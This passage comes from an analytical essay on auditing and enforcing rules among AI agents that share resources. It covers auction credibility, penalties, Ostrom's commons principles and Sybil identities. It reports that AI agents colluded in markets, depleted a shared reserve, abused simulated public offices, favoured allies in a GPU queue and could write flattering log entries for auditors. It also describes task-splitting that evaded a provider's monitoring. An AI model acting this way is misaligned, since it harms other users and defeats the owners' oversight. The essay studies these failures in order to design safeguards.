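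Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the problem of false reports with a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The other computers can check what the station sent, but they would need a second station to check the wind. Agents sometimes log their reasons. One agent moved another up the GPU queue and wrote "Creating an ally". But an agent that expects an audit could write something more flattering. Rules about what agents do, such as a limit of three urgent claims a month for each agent, are therefore better than rules that require good motives.

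### Breaches that no single log shows

In the storage example, B's own log was enough to prove that it had broken the protocol, once the witnesses had all of it. But a group can break a rule even when every agent's log is complete and in order. Suppose A, B and C share a budget of 100 million tokens and each spends 40 million. An auditor who checks the agents one at a time finds three reasonable amounts, and has to add them up to see that the group spent 120 million and went over budget.

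Auditing each agent separately is enough if the rules for individual agents guarantee the result for the group. For example, if three agents each have a limit of 33 million tokens, an agent that uses 40 million is at fault, and the total can't exceed 99 million if all three stay within their limits. Individual limits waste tokens when one agent needs more than its limit and another needs less, so a group may prefer to set a shared cap and audit the agents' combined use.

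Other joint breaches have no such fix. Any agent is allowed to skip an auction, so bid rotation can be detected only by comparing many nights of bids from all the agents. Agents can also divide a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how hackers got past a provider's monitoring this way, and argues that a group of agents often lacks the safety properties of its members.

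A combined audit requires owners to share their logs, which may reveal what they are working on. PeerReview has the same problem because any computer can inspect another's log. The PeerReview paper advises keeping secret data out of the part that witnesses check.

### Cheating by the auctioneer

The party that allocates the resource can cheat too. In the VCG auction for two slots, A bids $10, B bids $7 and C bids $4, so A and B should each pay $4. But only the auctioneer sees all the bids, so it could tell A and B that the highest losing bid was $6.90 and collect $13.80 instead of $8. Each winner would still pay less than it bid, so neither would have reason to suspect a lie.

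Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auctioneer's departure from the rules a safe deviation if everything each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction. An auction is credible if the auctioneer can't do better with a safe deviation than by following the rules. As a real example, they quote an auctioneer in Connecticut whose business had charged a trusting customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

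They show that an auction can have any two of three desirable properties but not all three:

| Auction | One sealed bid per agent | Truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners pay the highest losing bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Winners pay their own bids | Yes | No | Yes |
| The price rises until enough bidders quit | No | Yes | Yes |

When winners pay their own bids, the auctioneer can't raise the price by lying about another bid. In an auction with a rising price, the bidding should stop when C quits at $4. The auctioneer could pretend that C is still bidding, but it doesn't know that B will quit at $7, and it loses the sale if it pushes the price too high for B. If the auctioneer sets the right minimum price at the start, it can expect to lose at least as much from bluffing as it gains.

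The proof covers a single item, a revenue-maximising seller, and bidders whose values are independent and follow the same distribution. In their *Supplement to "Credible Auctions"* (2020), Akbarpour and Li also apply the idea to auctions of several items. Credibility is more fragile than the table suggests. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that if the seller's own costs are private, even the best auction in which winners pay their own bids may stop being credible. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) points out that a bid may not limit the price, because if B bids $5 for a slot worth $7 and the auctioneer then demands $6, B does better to pay than to walk away.

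### Sealed bids that everyone can check

The auctioneer couldn't lie about the bids if everyone saw them, but agents that bid late could then react to those that bid early. Commit and reveal keeps the bids secret until nobody can change them. Suppose only one slot is for sale, so that A should win and pay B's bid of $7:

1. Each agent combines its bid with a long random number and sends the auctioneer a hash of the two. Without the random number, others could hash every likely bid and look for a match.
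2. The auctioneer forwards all the hashes to all the agents.
3. Each agent reveals its bid and random number, and the auctioneer forwards these too.
4. Each agent checks the bids against the hashes and works out the winner and the price for itself.

The weak point is that an agent can commit to a bid and never reveal it. If the others wait, one agent can block the auction. If they start again, the bids already revealed are no longer secret. If they count the missing bid as zero, an auctioneer can exploit that rule, as Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) show in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*. The auctioneer invents four bidders and commits to bids of $8, $9, $11 and $12 for them. After A reveals its $10 bid, the auctioneer reveals the $8 and $9 bids and never reveals the other two. Every revealed bid matches its hash, but A now pays $9 instead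 of $7.

Ferreira and Weinberg propose fining whoever is behind each unrevealed bid and giving the money to the winner. At $2 a bid, hiding the 11 and the 12 costs the auctioneer $4, while the trick earned it only $2. They prove that a large enough fine makes honesty the auctioneer's best strategy if very high values are rare enough. For some distributions with more extreme values, no fine is large enough, even with only one real bidder. An honest agent that crashes between committing and revealing also has to pay the fine.

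### Agents that run the mechanism themselves

Without an auctioneer, the agents have to pass on one another's bids and calculate the prices, which gives them new ways to cheat. If C's bid of 4 reaches the others through A, A can change it to 0, and then A and B get the two slots for nothing. VCG's truthfulness doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only what agents say about their own needs.

Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, call a mechanism faithful if no agent can gain by misreporting its needs, tampering with messages, calculating wrongly, or any combination of these, as long as the others follow the rules. Faithfulness is weaker than ordinary truthfulness because an agent's best choice depends on what the others do.

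To make a mechanism faithful, designers can have several agents do the same calculation and penalise any that deviate, or avoid giving agents calculations in which they have a stake. Signatures protect messages in transit. Shneidman and Parkes applied these methods to networks that pay one another to carry internet traffic. Each network's neighbours repeat its calculations, and a trusted bank compares the results and lets the process continue only once the results match.

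The bank is a small coordinator, and the proof also assumes that agents don't collude. A and B both gain from a low price, so neither can be relied on to check the other. C could report that A changed its bid, but it has nothing to gain because it loses the auction either way. Shneidman and Parkes assume that an indifferent agent follows the rules, whereas *Designing Local Distributed Mechanisms* (2024) assumes a payment that makes reporting cheating worthwhile.

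### What hardware and mathematics can certify

Hardware attestation can replace some of this checking. A chip contains a secret key that even the machine's owner can't read. When a program starts, the chip hashes the program and signs the result, which others can compare with the published auction program's hash to check which program started. They still have to trust the chip's maker, and the program may have bugs or receive false bids. Haeberlen and colleagues also point out that this approach needs a trusted operating system and a way to certify both hardware and software. For an agent, attestation could show which model and instructions B's machine loaded, but not what B will do with them.

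A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. The auctioneer could prove that it chose the highest of the committed bids and set the right price, and the agents would learn nothing about the bids beyond what the outcome reveals. The three agents with a common budget could prove that they had used at most 100 million tokens in total, without disclosing how many each had used. But these proofs wouldn't show that the bids came from real bidders or that the usage figures were complete, so an auctioneer that had invented a bid of $6.90 could still prove that $6.90 was the correct price.

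Larger calculations take more computation to prove. An auction of two slots takes a few comparisons, whereas a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. Rounding also complicates proofs about models, because honest runs can differ. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing model providers, therefore measures how far a run is from an ideal one with exact arithmetic and looks for differences too large to be rounding errors.

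### Proof of work done is not proof of a job well done

Even a perfect proof of what an agent did does not answer the fourth question. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a dispute procedure to address this gap. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, so it is a proposal from one author at SwarmSync.AI and not a standard.

Stone divides disputes into two classes. A program can settle the first from the evidence, such as a broken hash chain, the use of an expired permission or an agent clearly exceeding its instructions. Disputes over whether the work was good enough or what an unclear instruction meant go to arbitrators the owners agreed on beforehand. Only the owners can bring a dispute, though their agents can alert them to a problem.

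In Stone's example, a business tells its agent to book a hotel in Portland. The agent pays $250 for a room in Portland, Maine, but the business meant Portland, Oregon. Every signature is valid and the log is accurate. The instructions didn't name the state, and the list of tests the booking had to pass was empty. The arbitrators return $175 to the business and let the seller keep $75, because the business was partly to blame.

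Owners can move disputes from the second class to the first by writing tests in advance. A one-line test requiring the hotel to be in Oregon would have let a program reject the booking. A's owner could likewise require tonight's job to produce a trained model that passes a given test. But if A runs the wrong experiment without error, the model may still pass, and C will have gone without a slot for no benefit.

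## Enforcing the rules

When A has run a job on its night off, the owners need enforcement as well as proof to give B its slot back and stop A from doing the same tomorrow. Enforcement can take the form of prevention, which makes a breach technically impossible, or sanctions, which penalize a breach once someone has detected it.

The machine could prevent breaches by rejecting any job submitted without a licence, such as a signed ticket for one slot on one night. Alternatively, it could accept every job, and the owners could sanction breaches by fining anyone whose agent used more than its share.

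Preventing violations requires a checkpoint that every job has to pass and a rule that a program can apply before the job starts. A program can apply "one licensed job per slot" but not "call a job urgent only if it is", because it can't judge urgency. Sanctions can cover any rule that auditors can check afterwards, but somebody has to detect the breach, decide who is responsible and collect the penalty.

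Prevention also gives up flexibility. Suppose C's owner discovers at 9:45 p.m. that a model its customers rely on is faulty, and that retraining it that night would save $100. A and B have the slots. If the penalty for taking B's slot is a $50 fine, C can take the slot and still save $50 after paying the fine. The fine also more than covers the $7 that B's owner loses. A machine that checks licences would reject C's job unless B answered in time to sell its licence. One compromise is an emergency override, which lets the job in but records it, so that C's owner has to justify the breach later or pay. Many hospitals handle access to patient records this way.

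### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose A can gain $10 by running a job on its night off, and the owners catch one such breach in five. A fine of F then costs A's owner F/5 on average, so it has to be at least $50 to cancel the gain. In general, a fine F with detection probability q deters a gain g if

qF ≥ g.

This assumes that auditors never fine an innocent agent. If they do so with probability e, obeying the rule costs eF on average, and breaking it adds only (q − e)F to the expected fines. With e at 2%, the fine has to rise to 10/0.18, or about $56. The owner also has to be able to pay the fine, so if A's owner has only $20 to lose, auditors have to catch at least half of all breaches.

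A smaller fine acts as a price for breaking the rule. When A takes B's slot, B's owner loses $7. A fine of $35 would cost A's owner the same $7 on average, so A would still take the slot, and the total value would rise by $3. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), which proposes governing AI agents through outside rules and penalties, likens sanctions to a tax that makes agents bear the harm they do to others. But its proof requires a sanction larger than any agent's gain from a breach, which would also deter breaches that do more good than harm.

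Agents that meet every night can also punish a breach by cooperating less afterwards. If this costs the offender L in every later round, and d is the weight it puts on the next round relative to the current one, it has reason to comply as long as

g ≤ dL/(1 − d).

Suppose the others respond to A's breach by keeping it off the machine one extra night in five, which costs A's owner an average of $2 a night. If A gives each night's losses d = 0.9 times the weight of the previous night's, the later losses are worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = $18, which exceeds the $10 gain from the breach. With d = 0.8, they add up to only $8, and the breach pays. An agent that is impatient or likely to leave soon has a low d, and one that can return under a new name may escape the later losses. If the others notice only one breach in five, the expected loss at d = 0.9 drops from $18 to $3.60.

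### Do language-model agents respond to penalties?

An agent usually has no money of its own, so its principal pays any fine. If the agent knows about the fine and has instructions to protect its principal's money, it can take the fine into account before it acts. Otherwise, the agent's behavior doesn't change until the principal notices the bill and rewrites the instructions or replaces the agent. For example, an agent instructed only to finish training by 6 a.m. has no reason to avoid a $50 fine.

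*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to the proposal with the same main title, tested fines in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products. They couldn't talk to each other, but they could collude by dividing the market, with each firm making mostly one product.

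The study compared three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion, the second added a written ban to the agents' prompts, and the third used a program that checked the public market data for signs of collusion and applied escalating penalties. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and as a last resort a temporary suspension. Two rounds of good conduct earned a credit towards a lower fine. Before each round, the agents received a notice of their current status and how to recover. Each regime had 90 runs across six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

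| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban made little difference on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Monitoring and penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. They worked more by correcting agents than by deterring them, since 81 of the 90 runs triggered at least one warning or penalty. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

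These agents had good reason to respond, because their prompts told them to maximise the firm's profit and the fines reduced it. But it is unclear how much the fines contributed, because the notices also told agents to diversify their products and the main comparison had no group that received the notices without the fines. The collusion score was based on market concentration and specialisation, which the program also monitored, so agents may have learned to avoid the warning signs without competing harder. Profits fell from about 79,800 to 66,800, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the fines themselves, so the drop doesn't measure how much buyers gained.

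Later losses seem to restrain agents less reliably. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, a July experiment by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), four copies of a model each managed one household's electricity. Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and was 2.75 kWh short, so together they needed 11 kWh from a shared reserve. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it regrew fastest. An agent could store surplus energy, contribute some to the reserve, switch off flexible demand or draw on the reserve. The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own household supplied and warned it that heavy use could reduce what the group had later. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

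The experiment varied how fast the reserve regrew. The table gives the average shortfall of the reserve below its fastest-growing level, over ten runs of 24 rounds for each combination:

| Most the reserve could regrow per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

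In the hardest condition, the households could have sustained the reserve by each taking about half a kWh less a night, but they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They then had to buy energy from the grid, and at least 93% of these purchases came in the second half of the run. More reasoning helped only Gemini, whose average shortfall fell from 45.5% to 10.2%.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely selfish households would do at different values of d, the weight they place on the future. At d = 0.95 they would preserve the reserve, but at d between 0.90 and 0.92 they would deplete it about as much as the models did. This small difference in d has a large effect because a threatened nightly loss can deter a gain of up to d/(1 − d) times its size. A threatened loss of $2 a night would deter a gain of up to $38 at d = 0.95, where the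 multiple is 19, and $18 at d = 0.90, where it is 9.

The models may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to coordinate, so they don't necessarily discount the future at that rate. The experiment also didn't test penalties. But it gives owners a reason to prefer immediate fines, sent with a notice the agent will read, over the threat of losing turns next month.

### Deposits and smart contracts

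A fine has no effect if A's owner refuses to pay it. A deposit avoids this problem because A's owner hands over the money in advance, say $50, and loses it if A breaks the rules. Somebody trustworthy has to hold the deposit. Where the owners can't agree on anyone, they can use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that controls money according to fixed rules. It might work like this:

1. A's owner pays $50 into the contract before A's turn.
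2. When A's job ends, the machine sends the contract a signed record of the time.
3. If the job ended by 6 a.m., the contract returns the $50.
4. If it ran over, the contract pays the $50 to the owner of the next agent in line.

The contract can check a signature, compare two times and move the money it holds, and neither owner can stop it. It works best when the breach happens inside the contract. In a commit-and-reveal auction, for example, the contract can detect on its own which bidders never revealed their bids and take the fines from their deposits.

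But the contract can't check the GPU directly. It depends on the machine's report, and a false report moves the money just as a true one does. A's owner could profitably offer the machine's operator a bribe of up to $50. The contract also needs a rule for missing reports. If it returns the deposit to A when no report arrives, A gains by blocking the report, and if it pays the deposit to the next agent, that agent gains by blocking it. The owners could require matching reports from two of three observers, but then two parties besides the operator need a way to see when the job ended.

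Deposits are also harder on some owners than on others. A $50 deposit is worth five nights on the GPU to A, but more than twelve to C. The money must stay locked up until auditors have had time to find a breach. And a contract that checks only the 6 a.m. deadline will take the deposit even if A ran late because of an emergency that everyone would have excused.

### Rules that users enforce themselves

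People shared resources for centuries without deposits or blockchains. In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin popularised the tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking more, until the resource collapses. According to the National Research Council's *Collective Behavior* (2015), he thought the problem had no technical solution and that human morality would have to change. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that collapse isn't inevitable. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that had long managed their own pastures, forests and irrigation systems, and identified eight principles that the successful ones tended to follow.

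Two of the principles concern enforcement. Monitors are users or answer to the users, and sanctions are graduated, with light penalties for first offences and heavier ones for repeated or serious offences. Monitoring can take little effort if the rules are well designed. When farmers take turns with irrigation water, the next farmer is waiting and will notice at once if the current one runs over. Likewise, if A's job overruns its GPU slot and is still running at 6 a.m., the agent with the next slot finds out when it tries to start.

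Graduated sanctions are harder to reconcile with the formula for fines. If A gains $10 from a first breach and expects a $5 fine, it should break the rule once. Light penalties made sense in Ostrom's communities, where people also cared about their reputation and were willing to comply as long as others did. Offenders learned that others had noticed, and those who had made a mistake weren't driven away. Pierucci and colleagues argue that AI systems may have no reliable equivalent of these motives, so enforcement has to rely on formal penalties alone. Yet they keep graduated penalties, because an institution that could only suspend agents would treat a minor anomaly like a serious breach. Since detectors make mistakes, this is a good reason to start with a warning, but a warning won't deter an agent that only weighs its gains against the penalty from breaking the rule once.

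Computer scientists have applied Ostrom's principles to electronic institutions, which are software systems that set the roles, permitted actions and penalties for a group of agents, however each agent works internally. In 2012, Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis wrote six of the eight principles as logical rules that a program can apply. In their simulations, the principles helped institutions last longer and keep their members. Pierucci and colleagues describe two earlier tools that work together. Designers specify an institution's rules in ISLANDER, and AMELI mediates between the agents and applies the penalties.

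Pierucci and colleagues write their own rules in a grammar that Ostrom developed with Sue Crawford. A complete rule states whom it covers, what they must or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they break it. An example would be "An agent must end its job by 6 a.m. if another agent has the next slot, or else its owner pays $50." Without the last clause, this is only a norm, and they think a prompt can't provide more than a norm. The weak effect of the written ban in the Cournot market is consistent with this view. But it doesn't show that prompts never work, because the ban competed with an instruction to maximise profit.

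Institutional fixes may also help agents that share a goal, because such agents can each act sensibly and still get poor results as a group. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (9 December 2026) examines five classic examples: the tragedy of the commons, free riding, coordination failures, information cascades (in which agents follow one another instead of their own evidence) and the proliferation of rules. Four of them had occurred in the company's internal systems, where groups range from a few agents to thousands. Its researchers reproduced the failures in controlled experiments and tried fixes from political economy, such as different rules, processes or incentives. They are optimistic that these tools can help with some of the problems, at least in the short run, but describe the evidence on which ones carry over to agents as an early hint. Since the proliferation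 of rules is itself one of the failures, answering every breach with a new rule may create further problems.

### Who enforces when nobody governs all the agents?

A company can impose fixes on its own agents, but it has no such power over other people's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government from August, distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents have. For the GPU, they might look like this:

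| Setting | Example | Who can enforce the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | One company owns A, B and C | The company, which can change or shut down any of them |
| Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | Three companies share the machine under a contract | Whoever the contract appoints, with the powers it grants |
| An open environment has no central authority | Agents from anywhere can ask for a slot | The machine's operator, but only on that machine |

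Reid and colleagues conclude that with each successive setting, controls move further beyond the reach of a single organisation and towards shared agreements, public infrastructure and collective action. They don't examine cases where the people behind the agents break their agreements. That is a large gap for enforcement, because a fine against an agent works only if its owner pays or has already left a deposit.

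Even in an open environment, most resources have an operator who can refuse service. The operator can reject an agent's job without knowing who owns the agent, so prevention is often possible where fines aren't. Disputes that involve more than one operator are harder to handle. For example, an agent might reserve a GPU on one platform and a dataset on another, then lose both because each platform blames the other for a delay. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects such gaps to be common, with a few platforms governing their own agents tightly and nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer an arrangement like that in markets, where different institutions hold different powers. He suggests asking whether someone harmed by an outcome many agents produced can reach anyone with the authority to put it right.

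If no one has that authority, agents may enforce their claims themselves, as they did when they locked one another out in Anthropic's translation experiment. Each agent then judges its own case. If A kills B's job, claiming B's turn is over, B has no protection against A being wrong or lying.

### Enforcers that break the rules

An appointed enforcer may abuse its power too. S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, placed language-model agents in simulated public offices, such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament. The offices operated under one of three sets of institutions, which differed in how much power the executive had and who oversaw it. S P and Kumaraguru labelled these communist, socialist and federal but didn't mean them to represent real governments. Another language model then looked for abuses in the transcripts. The table gives the share of runs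 with at least one case of what the study calls core corruption, meaning a direct abuse of authority or an improper exchange of value:

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.0% | 30.0% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |

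S P and Kumaraguru conclude that institutions matter more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt under nearly all institutions. The table supports this only in part. The socialist version, which spread authority and oversight most widely, had the lowest rate for four of the six models. But replacing Claude with Qwen3.5-2B under the communist version raised the rate by 80 percentage points, more than any change of institutions did for a single model. Institutions that suit one model may also be wrong for another, since GPT-5-mini did worst under the communist version and Claude did worst under the federal one.

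The rates are also imprecise. Most are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs each. Seeing no corruption in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. S P and Kumaraguru also tried some light safeguards, which reduced the risk in some settings but didn't reliably prevent severe abuse. They recommend testing such systems before giving them real authority, and keeping a person in charge of decisions with serious consequences.

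The formula for fines also applies to enforcers. If the enforcer catches A and can impose a $50 fine, A's owner would pay it almost $50 to ignore the violation. If the other owners discover one crooked decision in five, the enforcer needs to have about $250 at stake, five times as much as A. The owners can reduce the required stake by giving the enforcer less discretion. If the penalty follows directly from the machine's record and everyone can read that record, they would notice almost every crooked decision, and a stake of little more than $50 would be enough. The owners should also not let the enforcer keep the fines, because it would then earn $50 from every false conviction.

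## Agents that change, copy or multiply their identities

Rotations, karma balances and penalties all depend on knowing which agent is which. A $50 fine won't deter agent A's owner if A can drop its name after a breach and come back the next night as a newcomer. People are rarely hard to identify, because each person has one body and can't copy it. An agent is software, so its owner can copy it in seconds or replace it part by part.

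### What counts as the same agent?

An agent runs on a model and has a prompt, a memory and a set of tools. It signs its messages with a secret key and acts for an owner. Any of these six can change while the others stay the same, and other agents can often verify only the key. Asking the agent whether it has changed doesn't help much, because its account of its own identity can stay stable while the identity it acts on drifts (*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, 2026).

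*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity include its operator, model version, permitted tasks and evidence of its past behavior, as well as a name or wallet address. Recording these details makes changes visible, but someone still has to decide which changes matter.

That depends on the purpose of the record. A record of reliability helps others predict what an agent will do, so it should follow the parts that produce its behavior: the model, prompt, memory and tools. Claims, credits and penalties determine who may use a resource and who owes what, so they should generally follow the owner. Three cases test this division:

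| Change | Claims and credits | Penalties | Record of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's owner starts a second copy of A | The copies share one turn and one balance | Apply to both copies | Applies to both until they diverge |
| A's owner replaces A's model | Stay with A | Stay with A | Starts again, with the old record still visible |
| A's owner sells A's account | Pass to the buyer if the rules allow resale | Unpaid fines and suspensions stay on the account, and the offences also stay on the seller's record | Continues only if the buyer leaves the agent unchanged |

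If each copy inherited all of A's 6 credits, the owner could double its balance by copying a file. If a suspension covered only the copy that broke the rule, the owner would use the other one. But a stranger who steals or licenses the software gets none of A's claims, because those belong to A's owner.

An upgrade may replace a model that always finished by 6 a.m. with one that doesn't, so the old model's record is weak evidence of how the new one will behave. But the owner still owes any unpaid fine, because otherwise a routine update would cancel it. The other owners might reasonably lift a suspension early if the old model caused the breach and the new one passes a test.

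When an agent's account is sold, penalties have to stay with both the seller and the account. If they stayed only with the seller, the seller could transfer the account to its own subsidiary, which could use it without the penalties. If they stayed only with the account, the seller could sell it to a stranger and open a new one. An honest buyer can check for unpaid fines and offer less.

### Extra names, new names and stolen names

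An owner can abuse identities in three ways. Sybil identities are several names that one party secretly controls, for example to get more turns. Whitewashing means dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one. Impersonation means acting under a name that belongs to someone else.

Digital signatures help against impersonation, because an impostor can't sign as another agent without that agent's key. They don't stop an agent from changing or multiplying its identities, since its owner can create any number of keys and sign correctly with each.

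Signatures also help only if agents check them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents that had email accounts and used the chat service Discord. Some attempts involved impersonation, and identity spoofing was among the weaknesses found. Anyone on Discord can choose a display name, so a familiar name doesn't prove authority. The agents could also edit their own operating instructions, so a person they mistook for their owner might have been able to change those instructions. The study shows that such attacks are possible, but it doesn't establish how often they succeed, because the set-up ignored the software's security advice against letting untrusted people message an agent directly.

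Sybil identities are most damaging when a rule treats all names equally. Suppose ten agents take equal turns on a GPU, and one of them registers under ten names. The rotation now has 9 + 10 = 19 names, so this agent gets 10 of every 19 turns, or 53%. Each of the others drops from 10% to about 5%. If they all respond by registering ten names each, every agent is back at 10%, but the rotation now has 100 names.

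Under some rules, an agent can't get a larger share by splitting its bid among several identities. For example, when agents get bandwidth in proportion to their bids, one bid of $3 buys the same share as three bids of $1 under different names.

### Telling strangers apart

To count turns per owner, agents need to know whether two names belong to different owners. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that without a trusted authority to certify names, one party in a network of strangers can always pose as several, except under unrealistic conditions.

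In his model, computers know one another only through messages. The only direct way for two of them to prove that they are distinct is to do something that one couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the time it takes to solve one. Douceur found four ways around such tests:

1. A powerful computer can solve several puzzles at once. If A's owner has 50 times as much computing power as the weakest member, A can pass as 50 agents.
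2. If newcomers take the test at different times, one computer can take it again and again under new names, without limit.
3. If members accept any newcomer that q existing members vouch for, q dishonest members can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like. One dishonest member with enough computing power can first create the q names.
4. If the members don't all test at the same time, even a weak computer can present a different name to each group of q members. With 100 honest members and five vouchers required, it can get 20 names accepted.

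To rule all this out, the members would need nearly equal resources and would have to test every name simultaneously. If they accepted a name because other members vouched for it, the number vouching would have to exceed the number of dishonest or faulty members. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. They are even less realistic for AI agents, whose owners range from students to companies with their own data centres.

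Reid and colleagues describe how the third method could work on agents' reputations. An agent registers many names that vouch for one another. Another agent that checks the ratings sees a popular, well-reviewed partner and misses the genuine warnings among the invented praise.

The authority in Douceur's result only has to decide who gets a name. The agents can then allocate resources without a coordinator. If A, B and C belong to three companies that have signed a contract, the contract already determines who gets a name.

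### One bidder, two bids

An agent can also use false names to manipulate an auction in which it could never gain by lying under a single name. Suppose a VCG auction offers two GPU slots. Agent E bids $10 for the pair because its job needs both. Agent F also needs both, but the pair is worth only $8 to F's owner. If F bids honestly, E wins and pays $8.

Instead, F enters under two names, F1 and F2, and each bids $9 for one slot. Together they bid $18, so they beat E. VCG charges each name for the harm it does to the others:

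| Name | Others' value without it | Others' value with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| F2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

F gets both slots for $2 and gains $6, while the total value falls from $10 to $8. The trick works because the auction treats F2's false bid as another agent's value when it calculates F1's payment, and vice versa.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, proved that changing the prices can't solve this without giving up efficiency. To see why with the same numbers, suppose F1 and F2 were two agents with different owners, each with a $9 job. An efficient auction would have to give them the slots. Either agent could lower its bid to just over $1 and still win, because that bid and the other agent's $9 would add up to more than $10. If the auction charged either agent much more than $1, that agent would gain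 by underbidding. F using two names would submit the same bids as two honest agents, so the auction has to offer F the same low prices.

VCG remains safe against bids under extra names when each bidder adds less value as more bidders join. This holds, for example, in an auction of identical items where no bidder values a second item more than the first. A, B and C each want only one slot, so none of them can gain from a second name. The risk arises when jobs need a combination, such as two slots or a GPU together with a dataset.

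A large market doesn't remove the problem by itself. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) studies BRACE, a mechanism that allocates bundles of indivisible goods at calculated prices but without real money. As the number of names grows, the gain from misreporting under any one of them shrinks towards zero. Nag proves that the same holds for owners only if every owner's share of the names also shrinks towards zero. An owner with ten names hardly matters once the market has 10,000, but one that keeps adding names to hold a tenth of the total may still gain by coordinating them.

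Nag also derived the cost per name needed to make Sybil identities unprofitable, which is roughly K/√n + S/n in a market with n names. K reflects what an owner can gain by misreporting under one name, and S reflects how strongly the owner's payoff responds to changes in the mix of names. If the market grows from 100 names to 10,000, the first term falls to a tenth and the second to a hundredth. These results assume that prices react smoothly to small changes in demand, which may not be true for a few large GPUs, where a single extra job can change who wins.

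### The price of starting over

When agents can easily take new names, newcomers are also harder to trust. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses a game in which players meet a random partner each round and see that partner's history. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets −1. If both cheat, each gets 0.

When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who have just cheated. A cheater gains 1, but to regain trust it must cooperate with its next partner while that partner cheats it. In that round it gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Cheating therefore has no expected benefit if a player has at least a 50% chance of still being in the game next round.

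If new names are free, a cheater can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Established players can prevent this by cheating every newcomer once, so that a cheater who takes a new name loses as much as the punishment would have taken. But a meeting between a newcomer and an established player then produces a total payoff of 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 2. If a tenth of the players are new in each round, 18% of meetings are of this kind, so the group loses at least 9% of its total payoff.

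Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group where players can change identities and sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains much more cooperation than one in which established players treat newcomers poorly until they build a reputation. If nobody made mistakes, players could protect newcomers from this treatment by threatening to stop cooperating forever after a single breach. When players do make mistakes, one accidental breach would end all cooperation under that threat.

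An entry fee is the alternative to distrust. How high it has to be depends on what a caught agent would otherwise lose. As in the condition for fines, g is the gain from a breach and q the chance of getting caught. P is the penalty for an agent that keeps its name, and f is the cost of a new name, including any worse treatment as a newcomer. R is the value of what the agent would leave behind with its old name, such as credits or a good rating. A caught agent chooses the cheaper of P and f + R, so a breach doesn't pay if

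q × min(P, f + R) ≥ g.

With the earlier figures of a $10 gain and one breach in five caught, P and f + R must each be at least $50. If A would lose $20 worth of credits, the entry cost must be at least $30. If a new name costs $2 and A loses nothing by abandoning the old one, a breach costs A only 40 cents on average, even with a fine of $1,000.

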